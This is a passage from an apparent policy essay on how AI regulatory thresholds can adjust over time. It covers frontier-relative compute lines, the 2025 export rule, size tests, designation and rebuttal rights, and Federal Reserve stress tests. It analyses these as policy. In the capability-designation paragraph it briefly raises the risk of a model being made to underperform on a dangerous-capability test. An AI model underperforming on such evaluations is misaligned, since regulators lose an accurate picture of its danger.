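A threshold can also move without a review. A law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that the number of newly covered models would then stay roughly steady. Nobody would have to forecast how fast training runs grow.

But somebody would have to know the size of the largest run, which developers usually keep secret. Suppose the largest known run used 10^27 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, 10^26. A startup that trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP is covered. If a rival then reveals a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold doubles and the startup is exempt, although its model hasn't changed. A company could even exempt its own smaller models by training one very large one.

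A moving threshold also assumes that danger keeps pace with the frontier, which suits a law about the most advanced models of the day but not one about a fixed level of danger. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so the most capable models may fall below a threshold based on the largest training run.

The US government tried a different kind of moving threshold in January 2025. The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week, required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations but exempted those less powerful than the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. As open models improved, the controls would have stopped applying to more closed models without any amendment to the rule.

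This follows the same reasoning as the Stanford team's lower bound for computer exports, since a government gains little by controlling something buyers can get elsewhere. It also removes the need to predict when open models will catch up. Officials still need a way to rank models, and different measures can produce different rankings. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but a lower capability score.

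The design lets any single company, including a foreign one, raise the threshold for everyone by publishing a stronger model. That is reasonable in an export rule, because the capabilities the rule would keep secret are already public. It would be perverse in a safety law, because the release of a dangerous open model would end the duties on equally dangerous closed ones.

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The department objected to the burden on companies and the harm to relations with other countries. Most of the controversy concerned the rule's limits on chip exports, and nobody ever had to apply the moving line, so the rule's withdrawal is poor evidence about that line.

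### Company size, designation and the right to object

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large AI developers as companies, regulators would forecast who will build the models instead of forecasting the models themselves. A company's spending appears in its accounts and changes more slowly than its models do. The company can usually tell months ahead whether it will cross a threshold such as the $1 billion a year in Anthropic's framework. It could try to stay below the threshold by splitting up, but a law can count affiliated companies together, as SB 53 does for revenue.

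A size test assumes that dangerous work stays in large companies. That is plausible for new capabilities, which have mostly needed very large budgets, but less plausible for capabilities that others can copy. If a model costs $100 million to train today and training efficiency triples every year, the same capability will cost less than $4 million after three years, even if chips get no cheaper. A spending test would not cover a small company that trained such a model.

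American banking law has a longer record with size tests. After the financial crisis, Congress applied stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply some of the rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion at the end of 2022. When it failed in March 2023, the government decided that the collapse threatened the wider financial system and protected all the bank's depositors. In its own review, the Federal Reserve put part of the blame on the lighter rules and also found serious failings by the bank's managers and by Federal Reserve supervisors.

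Officials can instead designate companies or models one at a time. The same post-crisis law let a council of regulators designate nonbank financial companies whose failure could endanger the financial system, and the council designated four. In 2016 a court overturned the designation of the insurer MetLife, partly because the council had assumed the company was in distress without assessing how likely that was, though its own guidance required it to. By October 2018 the council had released the other three, so no company was still designated. One of the three, GE Capital, had first sold much of its business, which was arguably a success for the regulators. But the council had to defend each decision separately.

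Designating models by capability has the advantage of measuring something close to the danger itself. The EU can already designate models below its compute threshold partly on benchmark results. But a developer can't test a model before training it, so it can't plan ahead as it can with a compute threshold. The developer may also have a reason to make the model do badly on the test. And regulators need to predict from a test score how much harm a model could do when used by people with more time and better tools than the testers.

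Letting developers rebut the presumption can make a compute threshold less dependent on an exact forecast. In the earlier example, missing a dangerous model was nine times as bad as covering a harmless one, and the best threshold was 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose every developer of a harmless model can prove its case, and doing so takes a tenth of the full burden. Missing a dangerous model is then 90 times as bad as covering a harmless one, and the best threshold falls to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if officials wrongly exempted one dangerous model in five, the best threshold would rise only to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

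The difficulty is the regulator's workload, since hundreds of models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025 and many more must have since. If the regulator takes a year to answer each objection, the developer of a harmless model bears most of the burden anyway, and the argument for a low threshold no longer holds. The right to object works best if the regulator has a short deadline and states what evidence will be enough.

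### Fixing the severity of a scenario in advance

Every year, the Federal Reserve tests whether large American banks could keep lending through a hypothetical recession. The results help determine how much capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, each bank must hold. Banks must hold more capital when the scenario is harsher, so they have a strong interest in a mild one.

In 2013 the Federal Reserve published a framework that limits its own freedom to choose. In the severe scenario, unemployment normally rises by 3 to 5 percentage points, about as much as in severe American recessions since the Second World War. If that doesn't bring it to 10%, it rises to 10% anyway:

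peak unemployment = the larger of 10% and (current rate + 3 to 5 points)

| Year of test | Starting rate | Rise in the scenario | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6.8% | 4.0 points | 10.8% |
| 2023 | 3.6% | 6.4 points | 10% |
| 2025 | 4.1% | 5.9 points | 10% |

The assumed rise in unemployment is largest when the current rate is low, so the test gets harder in good times, when banks and politicians are least likely to expect a recession. The Federal Reserve doesn't have to forecast next year's economy, but it does have to assume that future recessions will resemble past ones. That assumption failed in 2020. The scenario published that February had unemployment peaking at 10%, but the actual rate passed 14% in April. The Federal Reserve then added scenarios with peaks between 15.6% and 19.5%, which it could do only because the framework left it some discretion.

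A scenario can also include the wrong type of danger. Silicon Valley Bank lost money because interest rates rose, but in the severe stress test scenarios of 2022 and 2023 rates fell, as they usually do in a recession. The bank was not due to take the test until 2024, but taking it earlier might not have exposed the problem.

A rule with even less discretion failed more badly. In 1992 Congress wrote much of a stress test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into law, and their regulator later published the full model. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), by Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, found that the regulator never updated the model's estimates and that its house-price scenario was too mild. The companies kept passing the test until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008.

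Banks have pressed the Federal Reserve to be more open about its stress tests. In December 2024 several banking and business groups sued it for setting the tests without public comment. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models, seek comment on each year's scenarios, and write guides for setting more of the economic variables in them. It also kept the existing capital requirements until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models. Governor Michael Barr voted against the October proposals and warned that they would weaken the test. If banks know both the scenario and the model, they can move into assets that do well in the test without becoming safer.

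The banks' complaint has some merit, since the test determines billions of dollars of capital and a secret model is hard to challenge. Publishing the scenario's severity in advance seems safer than publishing all its details.

Coastal regulators could borrow the idea with little risk of gaming, because the rule doesn't affect sea level. New Jersey used the 83rd percentile of its projections both times but rounded the result down. If the department had committed in advance to rounding to the nearest half foot, the new science would have cut the requirement only from 5 feet to 4.5. Officials would still have had to choose an emissions scenario, so a complete rule would also need to specify how they choose it.

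### What happens when nobody acts

| Design | Forecast it still needs | Who must act to change the outcome | Can a company plan for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured trigger | Growth of the indicator during the lead time | Whoever pays for the next stage | Yes, if the trigger is public |
| Scheduled review | Change until the next review is finished | The agency, sometimes under a court order | Until the next review |
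| Line relative to the frontier | Whether danger keeps pace with the frontier | Nobody, if the size of the largest run is known | Poorly, because it depends on rivals |
| Company size | Whether dangerous work stays in large companies | Nobody | Yes |
| Designation | How dangerous one company or model is | The agency, case by case | Poorly |
| Fixed severity | Whether past extremes are a guide to future ones | Nobody, unless the rule itself needs changing | Yes, sometimes well enough to game it |

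When a rule relies on officials to act, they often act late. The EPA's reviews ran late, and the US government left its computer export limit unchanged for three and a half years despite advice to review it annually. A legislature can allow for this by specifying what happens if officials do nothing. For instance, a compute threshold could fall to a third of its value each year unless the regulator publishes reasons for keeping it.

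That default relies on a forecast that efficiency will triple every year, but the forecast doesn't have to be accurate for the default to be better than a fixed number. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, the falling threshold is about 150 times too high after three years, while a fixed one is about 4,100 times too high. If efficiency improves only 1.5-fold a year, the falling threshold is 8 times too low after three years and the fixed one is 3.4 times too high. When errors are compared as ratios, the falling threshold has the smaller error whenever efficiency improves by more than about 1.7-fold a year, and most of the published estimates are well above that.

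For a law against catastrophic risk, the direction of the error also matters. If the regulator does nothing, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models, while one that falls too fast will cover too many harmless ones. The regulator will probably hear about the second error sooner, because developers of harmless models have a strong reason to complain.
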